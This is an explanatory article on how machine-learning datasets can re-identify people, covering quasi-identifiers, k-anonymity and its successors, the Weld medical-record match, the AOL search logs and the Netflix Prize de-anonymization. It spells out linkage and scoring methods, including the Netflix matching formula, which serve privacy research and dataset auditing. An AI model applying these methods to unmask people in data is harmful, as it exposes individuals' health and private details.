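# Assessing whether a machine-learning dataset can identify individuals

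## What it means for a dataset to identify someone

Machine-learning datasets are large collections of text, images, ratings or logs, most of which people produced and many of which describe people. Creators usually delete names before publishing a dataset, but readers may still be able to work out who is in it. Standard documentation forms for datasets therefore include a question about whether anyone can identify individuals from the data, directly or in combination with other data. *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez, 2025) dates research on this problem to the 1960s and traces the early methods to official statistics. Computer scientists began working on it in the late 1990s, as the web spread.

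The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) is the joint body of the EU's privacy regulators. Its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for public consultation, define identifying a person as distinguishing them from others within a given context, so that they can be treated differently. A name does this, and a job title or a date can do it in the right circumstances.

### An invented record

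Suppose a research group publishes a dataset of restaurant reviews, meant for training software to tell praise from complaint. The group has removed the reviewers' names. One record looks like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Text | "Birthday dinner at the Lantern again, my third since I came to Port Ellery to run the dialysis unit. Kitchen remembered I'm coeliac. The waiter with the swallow tattoo was rude to my son." |
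| Date | 14 March 2025 |
| Star rating | 2 out of 5 |
| Photo | A plate of sea bass, with two diners at the next table, faces visible |
| Reviewer code | R-20418 |
| Annotator code | 14 letters and digits, copied from the platform that supplied the worker |

Most of the clues are in the text. A small town probably has one dialysis unit, and the hospital's website may name the person who runs it, so a stranger could find a name within minutes by searching online. The stranger would then also know of a medical condition and a child. If the review is still online, searching for its exact wording may be even faster, because it can bring up the original page with the account name.

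Writing style can sometimes link a review to its author's account, even when the review contains no identifying facts. *Exploring Linkablility of Community Reviewing* (2011) reports a test on 1,076,850 reviews by 1,997 prolific contributors to the review site Yelp. The researchers set aside up to 60 reviews from each contributor and had software match them to the rest, using little more than how often each pair of adjacent letters occurred. Given a single review, the software ranked the right account first 11.7% of the time, compared with about 0.05% for random guessing. Matching was easier than it might be elsewhere because every contributor had written at least 330 reviews and the true author was always among the candidates. A match also identified only an account, which need not carry a real name.

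Utrecht University's *How to assess whether data contain personal data?* points out that a date is just a date until it refers to someone's birthday, and the text here turns this date into one, or nearly. Together with the restaurant's name, the date could also match a line in a booking list or a picture the reviewer posted elsewhere that evening. *Trilateral Large-Scale OSN Account Linkability Study* (2015) describes earlier work that did this kind of matching, using locations, timestamps and text to connect the accounts one user held on Twitter, Yelp and the photo site Flickr.

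The star rating contributes least. In the Yelp test, ratings alone led to the right account at most 2.5% of the time, even with 60 of them.

The photo shows two people who wrote nothing and may not know it exists. Friends would recognise them, and anyone with pictures labelled with their names could compare the faces. The image file may also contain the time and coordinates of the shot, unless someone removed them.

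R-20418 means nothing outside the dataset if the group drew it at random rather than reusing the site's own account number. But it links everything this person wrote in the dataset, so a reader can combine a review that mentions the job with another that might mention the street. Linked reviews also make it easier to match a writer by style. In the Yelp figures, the success rate rose from 11.7% with one review to 62.9% with five and 97.1% with twenty. NIST, the US standards agency, warns in its 2023 guidance on government data that such codes frequently raise the risk of re-identification, even when the key connecting codes to names is well protected.

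The dataset may also identify the annotator, whom the group paid to label the review as praise or complaint. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, gives each worker a 14-character code. *Amazon's Online Workforce Not So Anonymous After All* (UT Austin News, 2013) reports that a team from six universities found Amazon attached the same code to everything the worker did on its sites, although researchers had widely believed that the code existed only on Mechanical Turk. A web search for the code often turned up the worker's product reviews and wish lists, and in many cases a name and a picture. According to guidance from Iowa State University, the platform can automatically embed these codes in survey responses, so a research group may publish them without having decided to collect them.

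### Identifiers, codes and uniqueness

A *direct identifier* is a value that points to one person by itself, such as a name, an e-mail address or an account number. The Mechanical Turk codes of 2013 were direct identifiers, although they looked like random strings. An *indirect identifier*, often called a "quasi-identifier", can identify someone only in combination with other values. In the EDPB's example, a live camera shows a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one does both, so the combination picks out that person within that street.

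According to Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez, such a combination identifies a person only if the intruder knows that it applies to the target and it is unique in the population. "Runs the dialysis unit in Port Ellery" very likely meets both conditions. "Coeliac, two stars" is not unique in any sizeable population.

*Auxiliary data* is information outside the dataset that the intruder knows or can look up and match against it, here the hospital's staff page or the restaurant's booking list. *Linkage* means matching records about the same person across two datasets. *Re-identification* means linking a record without a name to the particular person it describes. In an example from NIST, a hospital removes names and patient numbers from a file of test results but leaves in the room and time of each visit. Anyone with a second list of rooms, times and names can join the two and put a name to every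 result. Because nobody can know whether such a list exists, NIST recommends avoiding the word "anonymization" and prefers "de-identification".

The caution is sensible because the word covers two different conditions. In *pseudonymous data*, codes replace names, but one person's records can still be joined. Data is anonymous only if nobody can realistically connect it to a person. The invented dataset is pseudonymous, whatever its documentation calls it. A pseudonym can be enough to identify someone even when there is no name behind it. In another of the EDPB's examples, several websites send an advertising company the pages each visitor has viewed, under a code that they compute from the visitor's device settings. The company never learns who the visitors are, but it can tell them apart and choose different advertisements for each, and the EDPB counts them as identified or identifiable.

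*Uniqueness* is the share of people who are the only ones with their combination of values. It matters a good deal whether one counts within the dataset or within the whole population. Utrecht University's handbook mentions a participant 2.10 metres tall, who may well be the only one in a study but is certainly not the only one in the country. A unique row also doesn't necessarily identify anyone. In *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), shows a table of six people, each with a different birth month. The table identifies nobody, even though every row is unique.

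*EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad* (2026), from the trade publication PPC Land, summarises a harder case in the EDPB draft. A cinema surveys its customers with thirty free-text questions. Nearly every set of answers is unique, but nothing in the survey connects a set to a person, so the data can still count as anonymous. The Yelp results give some reason to doubt this, since thirty free-text answers are also a sample of someone's writing.

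A recent experiment tested how often distinctive records could be linked to named people. In 2026 the European Commission ordered Google's parent company to share search data with rivals after removing user identifiers, suppressing queries with rare terms and breaking search histories into fragments of at most three queries. In *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised*, d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026) chose 98,501 people, built profiles of them from public sources and looked for their searches in the treated data. Google staff checked the suspected matches, many of which were wrong or impossible to verify. The re-identification rate was 0.094%, or fewer than one person in a thousand. However, each verified match took about three hours and cost roughly €105, which the researchers considered too little to deter anyone. The low rate applies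 to heavily treated data, so it is weak evidence about the risk in a dataset that has lost only its names.

### Three kinds of disclosure

Researchers usually distinguish three privacy harms. *Identity disclosure* means learning whose record this is, for example that record R-20418 belongs to the head of the dialysis unit. *Attribute disclosure* means learning something about a known person, such as that she has coeliac disease. *Membership disclosure* means learning that a person is in the dataset.

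*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) explains that identity disclosure and attribute disclosure can each occur without the other. If the review had read "nice soup", a reader might trace it to its writer but learn nothing confidential. Attribute disclosure could occur alone if a colleague of the writer knew that she reviewed the Lantern on 14 March, and the dataset held three reviews of the Lantern from that day whose only remaining personal detail was that each writer was coeliac. The colleague could not tell which review was hers but would still learn that she is coeliac.

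Some conclusions about a person do not count as disclosure, however. In the EDPB's example, someone who learns that "green is a popular colour" might guess that Connor likes green, but the guess is based on people in general, not on anything Connor supplied. When the reasoning is hard to trace, the EDPB suggests producing the release twice, once with the person's records in the source data and once without, and comparing how well the inference works each time. If it works equally well both times, it does not depend on the person's own data.

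Membership disclosure is often the mildest of the three. Appearing in a general collection of restaurant reviews shows only that a person reviews restaurants, and Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez point out that membership reveals nothing when a dataset covers an entire population, as a census does. Membership disclosure becomes serious when everyone in the data has something sensitive in common. If the research group had taken its reviews from a forum for coeliac diners, a person's presence would suggest that they have coeliac disease. NIST quotes older statistical writing in which the third type is instead "inferential disclosure", where a release lets someone estimate a fact about a person more accurately than they otherwise could.

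### Who is looking, and when

Whether a value identifies someone depends on the group of people it is meant to distinguish them from. The ICO notes that a year of birth may single a person out within their family but not within their class at school. It depends just as much on what the reader knows or can look up. The nurses on the dialysis unit could recognise their manager without searching online. The owner of the Lantern has the booking list and may hold a grudge. *Fighting Authorship Linkability with Crowdsourcing* (2014) describes a hypothetical merchant who takes offence at one account's reviews and tries to find the same person's other accounts in order to harass them. The review site can look up the account that posted the text, while a stranger in another country has only public information.

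The ICO calls this the "whose hands?" question. The EDPB's list of people to consider includes partners, friends, neighbours, investigative journalists, intelligence agencies and criminals, though not all of them matter in every case. It also advises against assuming that nobody would try to identify someone, because motives change and people sometimes identify others by accident. When anyone may download a dataset, most of these people matter at once, and the creator has reason to plan for the best-informed of them. If the creator's own staff try to recognise people in the data and fail, that is weak evidence about whether the nurses could.

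The answer can also change after publication, even if the data does not. The hospital might put up a staff page, the booking system might be breached, or the reviewer might repost her sea bass review under her own name years later. The EDPB observes that the likelihood of re-identification typically grows over time, and it expects AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, to cut the time and cost of gathering and combining public sources. It recommends repeating the assessment periodically, but this helps less once a dataset is public because, as NIST warns, a release is difficult if not impossible to recall. A statement such as "individuals cannot be identified" therefore applies only to particular readers at a particular date, even when its author specifies neither.

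### The people in the record

The record from Port Ellery involves six people. The reviewer wrote it and is also one of its subjects, the people whom the data describes. The waiter is another subject, and his tattoo and workplace would identify him to any regular customer. The reviewer's son and the two diners in the photo are bystanders, included in data that someone else made. The sixth person is the annotator. According to the EDPB's glossary, the same piece of information may relate to several individuals, and it then belongs to the record of each.

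Protecting one group does not automatically protect the others. D'Entremont and colleagues point out that the Commission's rules for Google's search data apply their anonymity standard only to the people who typed the queries, not to the people mentioned in them. It is also not always clear who belongs to which group. A search about an illness may concern the searcher, a child, a colleague, or something the searcher had been reading.

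A dataset can also contain information about its annotators, who are easy to forget because they seem to be only its makers. If all of one worker's labels carry the same code, together they form a record of that worker's judgements. In a dataset about politics or offensive speech, those judgements may be more revealing than anything in a restaurant review.

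## Removing names and grouping similar records, 1997 to 2007

In the 1990s, organisations that shared medical records usually deleted names, addresses and Social Security numbers and assumed that the rest was anonymous. One of them was the Group Insurance Commission (GIC), which bought health insurance for state employees in Massachusetts. It held nearly a hundred fields on every medical visit by about 135,000 employees and family members, including the diagnosis, the drugs prescribed and the patient's ZIP code (the US postcode), birth date and sex. Sweeney reports in *k-Anonymity* (2002) that the commission gave a copy of the data to researchers and sold another to industry because the data was believed to be anonymous.

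As a graduate student in computer science at MIT, Latanya Sweeney began testing the assumption that deleting names makes data anonymous. In *Weaving Technology and Policy Together to Maintain Confidentiality* (1997), she warned that it did not guarantee anonymity. In *Protecting Privacy when Disclosing Information*, Samarati and Sweeney called it a "common incorrect belief" that data is anonymous if it looks anonymous.

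### The governor's hospital record

Sweeney paid twenty dollars for the voter list for Cambridge, where the state's governor, William Weld, lived. It gave the name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex of 54,805 voters. The insurance data also had the last three fields, so anyone with both files could join them. Six people on the voter list had Weld's birth date. Three were men, and only Weld lived in his ZIP code. An insurance record with the same three values therefore appeared to be his, and it included diagnoses and prescriptions.

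Most people on the Cambridge voter list could also be singled out by a few details. Birth date alone was unique for 12% of them, and birth date with sex for 29%. Birth date with five-digit ZIP code was unique for 69%, and with the full nine-digit code for 97%. These figures measure uniqueness among voters, not all the city's residents.

### How many people are unique

Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, used 1990 census figures to estimate that 216 million of 248 million Americans, or 87%, were likely to have a unique combination of ZIP code, birth date and sex. The estimate fell to 53% when town replaced ZIP code, and to 18% when county did.

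A short calculation shows why three ordinary facts can do so much. Take a ZIP area with 8,000 residents, slightly fewer than the 1990 average. Eighty years of birth, 365 birthdays and two sexes give 58,400 combinations. If people are spread evenly over them, each of the other 7,999 residents has one chance in 58,400 of matching a given person. The probability that none of them does is

(1 − 1/58,400)^7,999 ≈ 0.87

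So about 87% of residents would be unique, and roughly a thousand would share their combination with someone else. This matches Sweeney's figure only by coincidence, because she used a different method. The calculation assumes that every age up to 79 is equally common, that births fall evenly through the year and that all ZIP areas are the same size. The last assumption matters a good deal because large areas hold more of the population than small ones. On his blog, the consultant John D. Cook does a version of the calculation with 25,000 residents and gets about 64%. Weld's ZIP area had about 35,000 residents, for which the formula gives 55%.

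Instead of calculating this probability, Sweeney divided the residents of each ZIP area into eight age bands and compared the number of people in each band with the number of combinations available to them. Ages 19 to 24, for example, allow 6 × 365 × 2 = 4,380 combinations. If an area had 4,380 or fewer people of those ages, she counted them all as likely to be unique, and if it had more, she counted none. But if every combination were equally likely, only about 37% of 4,380 people would be unique. The rule can also undercount. The ZIP code of the state university at Stony Brook, New York, had 4,666 residents in this band, so she counted none of them, although about a third would probably have been unique. Since most Americans lived in areas below the limits, the rule overstates the national figure.

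Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, calculated probabilities instead. The census shows how many people of each sex and age live in each ZIP area. If a group has n people and births are spread evenly through the year, the expected number whose birthday no one else in the group shares is n × (364/365)^(n−1). Adding up these numbers across all areas gave 61% of the population for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Golle lacked details of the earlier method and could not explain why it had produced 87%, but suggested that the 1990 data might have grouped ages too coarsely. Sweeney's all-or-nothing rule looks like a more important cause.

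Golle also varied the detail of the birth date, with these results for the share of Americans who were unique in 2000:

| Birth information, with sex | And ZIP code | And county |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Year and month | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Full date | 63.3% | 14.8% |

Removing the day and month of birth leaves almost no one unique on these fields, so for someone preparing a dataset, the difference between the rows matters more than the dispute over 87% or 63%. People who are not unique may still share their values with only a few others. With county and full birth date, 43.6% of the population were in groups of five or fewer.

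### Whether the match was proof

In *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (2012), the epidemiologist Daniel Barth-Jones disputes the usual telling of the Weld story. He points out that Cambridge had about 99,000 residents at the time and that the voter list covered only 55% of them. Another man with Weld's birth date and ZIP code could have been missing from the list, and the insurance record could have been his. The 2000 census counted 174 men aged fifty in that ZIP area, which gives a 62% chance that nobody else had Weld's birthday. With 150 men, the chance would have been 66%.

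The reasoning is sound, but the percentages are too low. They are based on all the men of Weld's age, although the voter list had already ruled out the registered ones. Barth-Jones estimated that about 35% of Cambridge's adults were unregistered, which would be about 61 of the 174 men. The chance that none of those 61 shared Weld's birthday is (364/365)^61, or about 85%. It would be higher if men of fifty registered more often than the area's many students. The match was therefore probably correct, but this is well short of proof.

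Barth-Jones also argues that the voter list was unnecessary. Weld had collapsed at a graduation ceremony on 18 May 1996, and television stations showed the footage repeatedly. Newspapers named the hospital and reported his tests, his discharge the next day and a diagnosis of influenza. Those details would have been enough to identify his insurance record without the list. Weld's case should not be treated as typical, because an ordinary patient gets no such coverage and a stranger would not usually know whether a given person was in the data. But ordinary patients could still be identifiable, since a colleague or neighbour may well know when and where they went into hospital.

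A later test provided better evidence because its results could be checked. Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013) reports that Sweeney's team examined 1,130 volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, which publishes health and genetic profiles. About 579 had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex. The team used voter lists and other public records to name 241 of them (42%), and the project confirmed 97% of those names, allowing for nicknames. AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?*, a page from Sweeney's own laboratory, puts the share of correct names at 84–97%. Gaps in the public records seem to have prevented many matches but produced few wrong ones. Barth-Jones himself accepts that full birth dates and ZIP codes put an unacceptable share of people at risk.

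### Hiding each record in a group

The US Social Security Administration already had a rule, described in Sweeney's 1997 article, that any combination of characteristics in its public files had to fit at least five people. Samarati and Sweeney turned this idea into a formal property of tables called *k-anonymity*. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of indirect identifiers in it appears in at least k rows. Someone who knows only a person's indirect identifiers then cannot pick out that person's row with confidence above 1/k, as *t-Closeness* (Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian, 2007) explains.

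Publishers reach this state by replacing values with broader ones (generalisation) or deleting them (suppression). The table below shows ten invented patients, with the version for release in the last column. An x stands for a deleted digit.

| Row | ZIP code | Born | Sex | Diagnosis | Released ZIP code and birth decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30411 | 1952 | F | Depression | 3041x, 1950s |
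| 2 | 30414 | 1955 | M | Depression | 3041x, 1950s |
| 3 | 30418 | 1958 | F | Depression | 3041x, 1950s |
| 4 | 30421 | 1973 | M | Prostatitis | 3042x, 1970s |
| 5 | 30423 | 1976 | F | Endometriosis | 3042x, 1970s |
| 6 | 30426 | 1979 | M | Prostatitis | 3042x, 1970s |
| 7 | 30412 | 1984 | F | Alcohol dependence | 3041x, 1980s |
| 8 | 30415 | 1986 | F | Opioid dependence | 3041x, 1980s |
| 9 | 30417 | 1989 | M | Cocaine dependence | 3041x, 1980s |
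| 10 | 30425 | 1921 | F | Hip fracture | Row deleted |

At the start every row has its own combination of ZIP code, birth year and sex, so k = 1. The publisher first removes the last digit of the ZIP code and rounds the birth year down to the decade. Rows 1 and 3 now match, but row 2 is still the only man in his area and decade, so k remains 1. Deleting the sex column puts rows 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9 into groups of three. k is still 1, because it is the size of the smallest group and row 10 is the only one with a birth year in the 1920s. The publisher could widen the birth ranges until row 10 matched other rows, but that would make the other nine rows less precise. Deleting row 10 loses less detail and leaves a table with k = 3.

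The method leaves the diagnosis column unchanged and treats it as the sensitive value, something an attacker wants to learn and does not already know.

### What a group still gives away

Suppose a neighbour knows that a woman born in 1952 and living in 30411 is in the file. Three rows match her, and all three list depression. The neighbour learns that she has depression without learning which row is hers, which is attribute disclosure without identity disclosure.

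In *ℓ-Diversity*, Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues call this a homogeneity attack and estimate how common it might be. They imagine 60,000 records in groups of five, with three possible diagnoses that are unrelated to the other columns. In about one group in 81, all five members would share a diagnosis, which would expose around 740 people. Diagnoses in real data vary with age and place, so the number could be quite different.

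The second group has a different weakness. A neighbour who knows that the target is a man can rule out endometriosis and conclude that he has prostatitis, even though the publisher deleted the sex column. Machanavajjhala and colleagues give a less clear-cut example, in which an attacker has narrowed a patient's illness to heart disease or a viral infection. The attacker knows that the patient is Japanese and that heart disease is rare among Japanese people, so the infection becomes nearly certain. k-anonymity limits what an attacker can do with the indirect identifiers, but not what else the attacker may know.

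The proposed remedy, *ℓ-diversity*, requires every group to contain at least ℓ "well-represented" sensitive values. The simplest version counts the different values. With ℓ = 2, the first group fails, and the second passes even though its men are exposed. A stricter version requires the entropy of the values, a measure of how evenly they are spread, to be at least log ℓ. Entropy is −Σ p log p, where p is the share of the group with each value. The second group fails this test for ℓ = 2 because two of its three members have the same diagnosis.

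The third group passes both versions with ℓ = 3, yet anyone in it evidently has an addiction. Li and colleagues call this a similarity attack. They also describe a problem with rare conditions. Suppose 1% of 10,000 people have tested positive for a virus, and one group is half positive and half negative. The group is as diverse as two values allow, but its members appear to have a 50% chance of being infected. A group with only negative results fails the test, although it reveals almost nothing that anyone would mind others knowing. Because only 100 people are positive, a table satisfying even the simple version could have at most 100 groups, each very coarse.

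Li and colleagues proposed *t-closeness*, which requires the distribution of sensitive values in each group to differ from the distribution in the whole table by no more than a threshold t. They argue that any useful release reveals the overall distribution, so the publisher should limit only what readers learn beyond it. They measure the difference as the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. Moving probability from a salary of $3,000 to $4,000 therefore counts for less than moving the same amount to $11,000.

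In the table of patients, depression accounts for three of the nine released rows but every row in the first group. If any two different diagnoses count as one unit apart, two-thirds of that group's probability has to move to match the whole table, so its distance from the table is 2/3. The other two groups happen to have the same distance. To reduce these distances, the publisher would have to mix areas and decades within groups, and the distance reaches zero when all nine rows form one group. The table would then list the diagnoses but not show how they vary with age or place. Li and colleagues accept this loss because a clear link between the indirect identifiers and the diagnosis also exposes people. But machine-learning models are often trained to find such links, so protection can remove the reason for publishing the data.

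### Tables with many columns

All three properties depend on the publisher knowing which columns an outsider could match. Samarati and Sweeney admitted that there were far too many semi-public sources, such as pharmacy records and membership lists, to anticipate them all. Health Data Management's *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards* quotes Sweeney as saying that the matching combination "does not have to be demographics", although her first example used them. Any unique combination that appears in both a nameless dataset and a named one can link a record to a person.

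*On k-Anonymity and the Curse of Dimensionality* (Aggarwal, 2005) examined the consequences of treating any field that somebody knows, such as an employer, as a possible indirect identifier. A table with many columns may then have many indirect identifiers. Even if the publisher keeps as little information as possible in each column, recording only whether a value is in the upper or lower half, d columns produce 2^d combinations. That is about a million for 20 columns and over a billion for 30.

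Aggarwal's formula gives the share of occupied combinations that contain at least two people. With N people and x = 1/2^d, it is

1 − N·x·(1 − x)^(N−1) / (1 − (1 − x)^N)

For 300 million people, roughly the population of the United States, the result is above 99% with 25 columns, about 13% with 30 and below 1% with 35. Even a dataset of the whole country could not keep k = 2 if it held 35 independent yes-or-no facts about each person.

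Real columns are rarely independent, and people with similar lives tend to share many values. Aggarwal therefore generated 10,000 artificial records in clusters and again split each column's values into two ranges. Clustering helped, but beyond 45 columns almost no record matched another. In artificial shopping data covering 100 products, the share of customers who matched at least one other customer fell rapidly once an attacker might know about purchases of 15 to 20 of the products. The exact numbers depend on how Aggarwal built the data, but in any dataset an added column can split a group of matching records and can never enlarge it. With many columns, publishers then have to suppress most of them or give up the guarantee that every record matches others. Aggarwal suggested that adding random noise might work better.

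Many machine-learning datasets have, in effect, a large number of columns, even when they appear to have only a few fields. The review from Port Ellery had one text field, but somebody might know the writer's job, birthday, illness, child or choice of restaurant, and each of these acts as a separate column. The letter pairs that linked Yelp reviews to their authors add hundreds more. A file of film ratings effectively has one column for every film, and a location log has one for every hour.

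Sweeney's definition also assumes that each person has one row. When several rows share a reviewer code, this assumption fails, because three matching rows may all belong to the same reviewer and hide nobody. To apply the definition, the publisher would first have to join everything one person wrote into a single, very wide row. Generalising that row would mean replacing "I came to Port Ellery to run the dialysis unit" with something like "works in health care", which would remove the natural wording that makes a text dataset useful. The problem remains, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) is about the difficulty of de-identifying such datasets before sharing them. If a dataset's documentation reports k-anonymity for age and postcode, the guarantee covers only those two columns, not the text beside them.

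## Search logs, film ratings and location traces, 2006 to 2015

Sweeney found Governor Weld's record through his birth date, sex and ZIP code, so the publisher could have prevented the match by coarsening those three columns. In 2006 AOL published what people had typed into its search engine, and Netflix published its customers' film ratings. Neither dataset had those columns, and both companies replaced names with numbers, but outsiders still identified some people in each.

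### The AOL search logs

At the end of July 2006 the internet company AOL posted three months of web searches on a public research site. The accompanying description, *500k User Session Collection* (2006), lists 21,011,340 new queries from 657,426 user codes. Each line held the user code, the query, the time and, if the user clicked on a result, its rank and web domain. AOL described the code as an anonymous ID number. It warned readers that many searches were sexually explicit, but not that the searches might reveal who had typed them.

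Each account's code stayed the same for all three months, so anyone could read one account's searches in order. Barbaro and Zeller (2006), in *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749*, traced one of these users for The New York Times. User 4417749 had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, for homes sold in one housing development in the same county, and for several people called Arnold. Many people could have made any one of these searches, but together they led to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn. She confirmed that the searches were hers when a reporter read some of them to her.

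The list also included hand tremors, bipolar disorder and the effects of nicotine. Arnold said that she often looked up illnesses for worried friends. A stranger who identified her from the searches could easily have drawn false conclusions about her health.

Other users were easier to find. The World Privacy Forum's *Public Comments* (2006), a complaint to the US consumer-protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), describes several ways to identify them. Many people search for their own names. One user had pasted part of a password-reminder e-mail containing their name into the search box, and the group could then connect the account's other searches to a phone number, a home address, a medical problem and a doctor. The search times were also a risk because they were exact to the second. The operator of a website that identified its visitors by name could check its logs for someone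 who had arrived from AOL at the time of a search, and then read that person's other searches. A teacher who had told a pupil to look up an unusual topic could also find that pupil's other searches, without any technical skill.

All these ways of identifying someone depend on the code that links an account's searches. The European Commission's 2026 rules for Google's data remove most of these links by breaking up each account's search history.

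It is unclear how many of the 657,426 accounts a reader could have identified. AOL's spokesman knew of only one person who had been identified, Arnold. The World Privacy Forum cites a newspaper report that another group had identified 10 to 15 people in a confidential filing. These counts come from about two weeks of browsing, not a systematic test, so they are a poor guide to the share of accounts that could be identified.

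AOL took the files down on about 7 August, but by the next day people were passing copies around on a file-sharing network, and other websites soon let anyone search them by keyword or user number. *Privacy breach spurs AOL shake-up* (Jesdanun, 2006) reports that AOL's chief technology officer left and that the company fired the researcher who had released the data, along with the researcher's supervisor. Bloomberg Law's *Court OKs $7.3 Million Class Settlement With AOL* (2013) reports that a federal court approved a settlement under which AOL would pay users up to $5 million. According to Top Class Actions' *Checks Mailed for AOL Search Data Class Action Settlement*, each claimant could receive at most $100, and AOL denied wrongdoing. The data remained available, and the computer scientist Jeff Huang, in *Web Search Query Log Downloads*, lists the AOL logs among the files that researchers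 can obtain without much difficulty, but warns that some reviewers will be unhappy to see them used.

### The Netflix Prize

Searches often contain names and places, so some of them identify people, but film ratings contain neither. In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, offered $1 million for an improvement to its film recommendation software. It gave contestants 100,480,507 ratings by 480,189 people, about an eighth of its subscribers at the end of 2005. Each rating consisted of a film, a score from one to five stars and a date.

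Netflix said on the contest's website that "all customer identifying information has been removed". It added that even people who knew all their own ratings and dates probably couldn't find themselves reliably in the data, because it had published only a sample and had altered some of it. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) tested these claims in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*.

Narayanan and Shmatikov's attack on the Netflix dataset had one precedent. In *You are what you say*, Frankowski, Cosley and colleagues (2006) tried to match members' public forum posts to their private rating histories on MovieLens, a film-recommendation service. Such matching is possible because few people mention or rate any one obscure film, so a person who has mentioned several has few possible matches. But Narayanan and Shmatikov point out that the method relied on everything a member had said in public,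 an average of 29 ratings, and could fail if someone mentioned a film without having rated it. The rating histories were also internal to MovieLens, so an outsider could not have carried out the attack. The Netflix dataset covered eighty times as many people as the largest public MovieLens release.

### How the matching works

Narayanan and Shmatikov's method gives every record in the dataset a score for how well it fits what the attacker knows. For each film that the attacker knows the target has rated, a record earns

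(1 / log n) × (e^(−r/1.5) + e^(−d/30))

Here n is the number of subscribers who rated the film, r is the difference between the two ratings in stars, and d is the difference between the two dates in days. (The paper prints the exponents without minus signs, evidently by mistake, since larger errors could then raise the score.) A perfect match adds 2 / log n to a record's score. This amount shrinks gradually as the errors grow, so a misremembered date lowers the right record's score but does not eliminate the record. A film missing from the record adds nothing.

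Dividing by log n gives more weight to films that few people rated. Hundreds of thousands of people may have rated a blockbuster, so knowing that the target is one of them rules out few candidates.

Suppose an attacker has heard a colleague talk about three films and knows roughly when the colleague rated them. Two records in the dataset fit best:

| Film | Subscribers who rated it | 1 / log n | Record X | Record Y |
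|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockbuster | 200,000 | 0.082 | Same stars, 3 days off: 0.156 | Exact match: 0.164 |
| Thriller | 5,000 | 0.117 | 1 star and 6 days off: 0.156 | Exact match: 0.235 |
| Obscure documentary | 50 | 0.256 | Same stars, 3 days off: 0.487 | Not rated: 0 |
| Total | | | 0.799 | 0.399 |

Record Y matches two of the films exactly, whereas X has an error on all three. X is still a much better match because of the documentary.

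The colleague may not be in the published sample, so the attacker accepts the highest-scoring record only if it leads the second-best by more than 1.5 times the standard deviation of all the scores. If the standard deviation is 0.05, X's lead of 0.4 is eight standard deviations, and the attacker accepts the match. If Netflix had left X out of the sample, Y would come first, but someone else who had seen the two better-known films might score 0.35. Y's lead would then be only about one standard deviation, and the attacker would reject the match.

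A simplified version of a proof in the paper explains why a handful of films is enough. Pick a film at random from the target's list, and suppose that any other subscriber's record has at most a 10% chance of agreeing with the target's on that film. The chance of agreeing on m films picked this way is then at most 0.1^m. Among 480,189 records, the expected number of false matches is at most

480,189 × 0.1^m

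With seven films, the expected number is about 0.05. If Netflix had published ten times as many records, the attacker would have needed only one more film, so a dataset's size does little to protect the people in it. The 10% figure is invented, and the real chance is higher for popular films. But even at 50%, 24 films would bring the expected number below 0.05. The argument holds as long as people's records differ a good deal, and most Netflix subscribers' records were not even roughly similar to any other in the dataset.

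### How often it worked

To measure the success rate, Narayanan and Shmatikov drew records from the dataset, took a few ratings from each, added errors and checked whether the method could find the original record. In the results below, the attacker knew the correct ratings to the exact star.

| What the attacker knew | Records singled out |
|---|---|
| 8 films, up to 2 completely wrong, dates within 14 days | 99% |
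| 2 films, dates within 3 days | 68% |
| 8 films outside the 500 most-rated, up to 2 completely wrong, no dates | 84% |

When two films were not enough to identify the target, they still narrowed the field to the equivalent of about eight equally likely candidates. In some cases, a rough estimate of how many films the target had rated, even one that was off by 50%, more than doubled the chance of success.

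The 84% figure is probably the most realistic of the three because it does not require rating dates. A colleague might mention eight films over lunch, but is unlikely to mention the day they rated each one on Netflix. The restriction to less popular films is not a serious obstacle either, as 80% of subscribers had rated at least ten films outside the top 500.

Netflix's two reasons for confidence, that it had sampled the data and altered it, did not hold up well. To test the effect of sampling, the researchers deleted the target's record and ran the search again, and the method usually recognised that the target was missing. To see how much Netflix had altered the data, they asked acquaintances for their own rating histories and found two of them in the dataset. At most 1 of 306 ratings had changed for one person and 5 of 229 for the other. Heavier alterations would have offered more protection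 but also disturbed the patterns contestants needed to predict ratings. Grouping similar records would not have solved the problem either, because each film acts as a separate column.

These tests show that an attacker with the right knowledge could have found most subscribers, but not how many an attacker would find in practice. To investigate that, the researchers looked for outside information on the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where people post ratings publicly, often under their real names. Because IMDb's terms restricted automated copying, they collected ratings from only a few dozen users. The method matched two of them to Netflix records. The match scores for these two records were 28 and 15 standard deviations above those of the second-best candidates. For nearly all the other users, the gap was at most 2 standard deviations.

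Matches as clear as these are very unlikely to be accidents, but nobody confirmed them with the people concerned, and Narayanan and Shmatikov described the exercise as a proof of concept. They matched only two of the half a million subscribers, and their sample was too small to estimate how many IMDb users could be identified this way. The exercise did show how much a single match can expose. One of the two users had rated political documentaries, films about Jesus and films with gay themes on Netflix, and those ratings suggested things about him that his public ratings did not reveal. The exposure may also be permanent. If he opens an account on another site under a new pseudonym and mentions some of the same films, a reader can trace that account to him as well.

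Netflix's assurance was accurate if "identifying information" means direct identifiers. Most readers would have taken it to mean that nobody could find a subscriber in the data, which was false. Many dataset cards contain a similar sentence that can be misread in the same way.

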